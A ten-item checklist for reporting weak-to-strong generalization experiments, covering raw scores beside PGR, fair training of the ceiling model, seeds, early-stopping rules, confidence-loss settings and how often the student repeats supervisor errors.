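1. Give the raw scores of the supervisor, student and ceiling, with the metric and the number of test questions, alongside PGR.
2. Give the strong model's score before weak training, and the prompt used to get it.
3. State when training stopped and whether any correct labels influenced that decision.
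4. Train the ceiling with the same method as the student, tune it as carefully, and combine the same number of models.
5. State how many settings each method had, including naive finetuning, and which data decided between them.
6. Run several seeds, report the average and spread instead of the best run, and explain what the seed changes.
7. State whether labels were soft or hard, and give the weight, warm-up and threshold of any confidence loss.
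8. Train a second copy of the weak model on the weak labels, to show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.
9. Report how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats.
10. Fix the rule for dropping datasets in advance, and keep one dataset unscored until the method is final.
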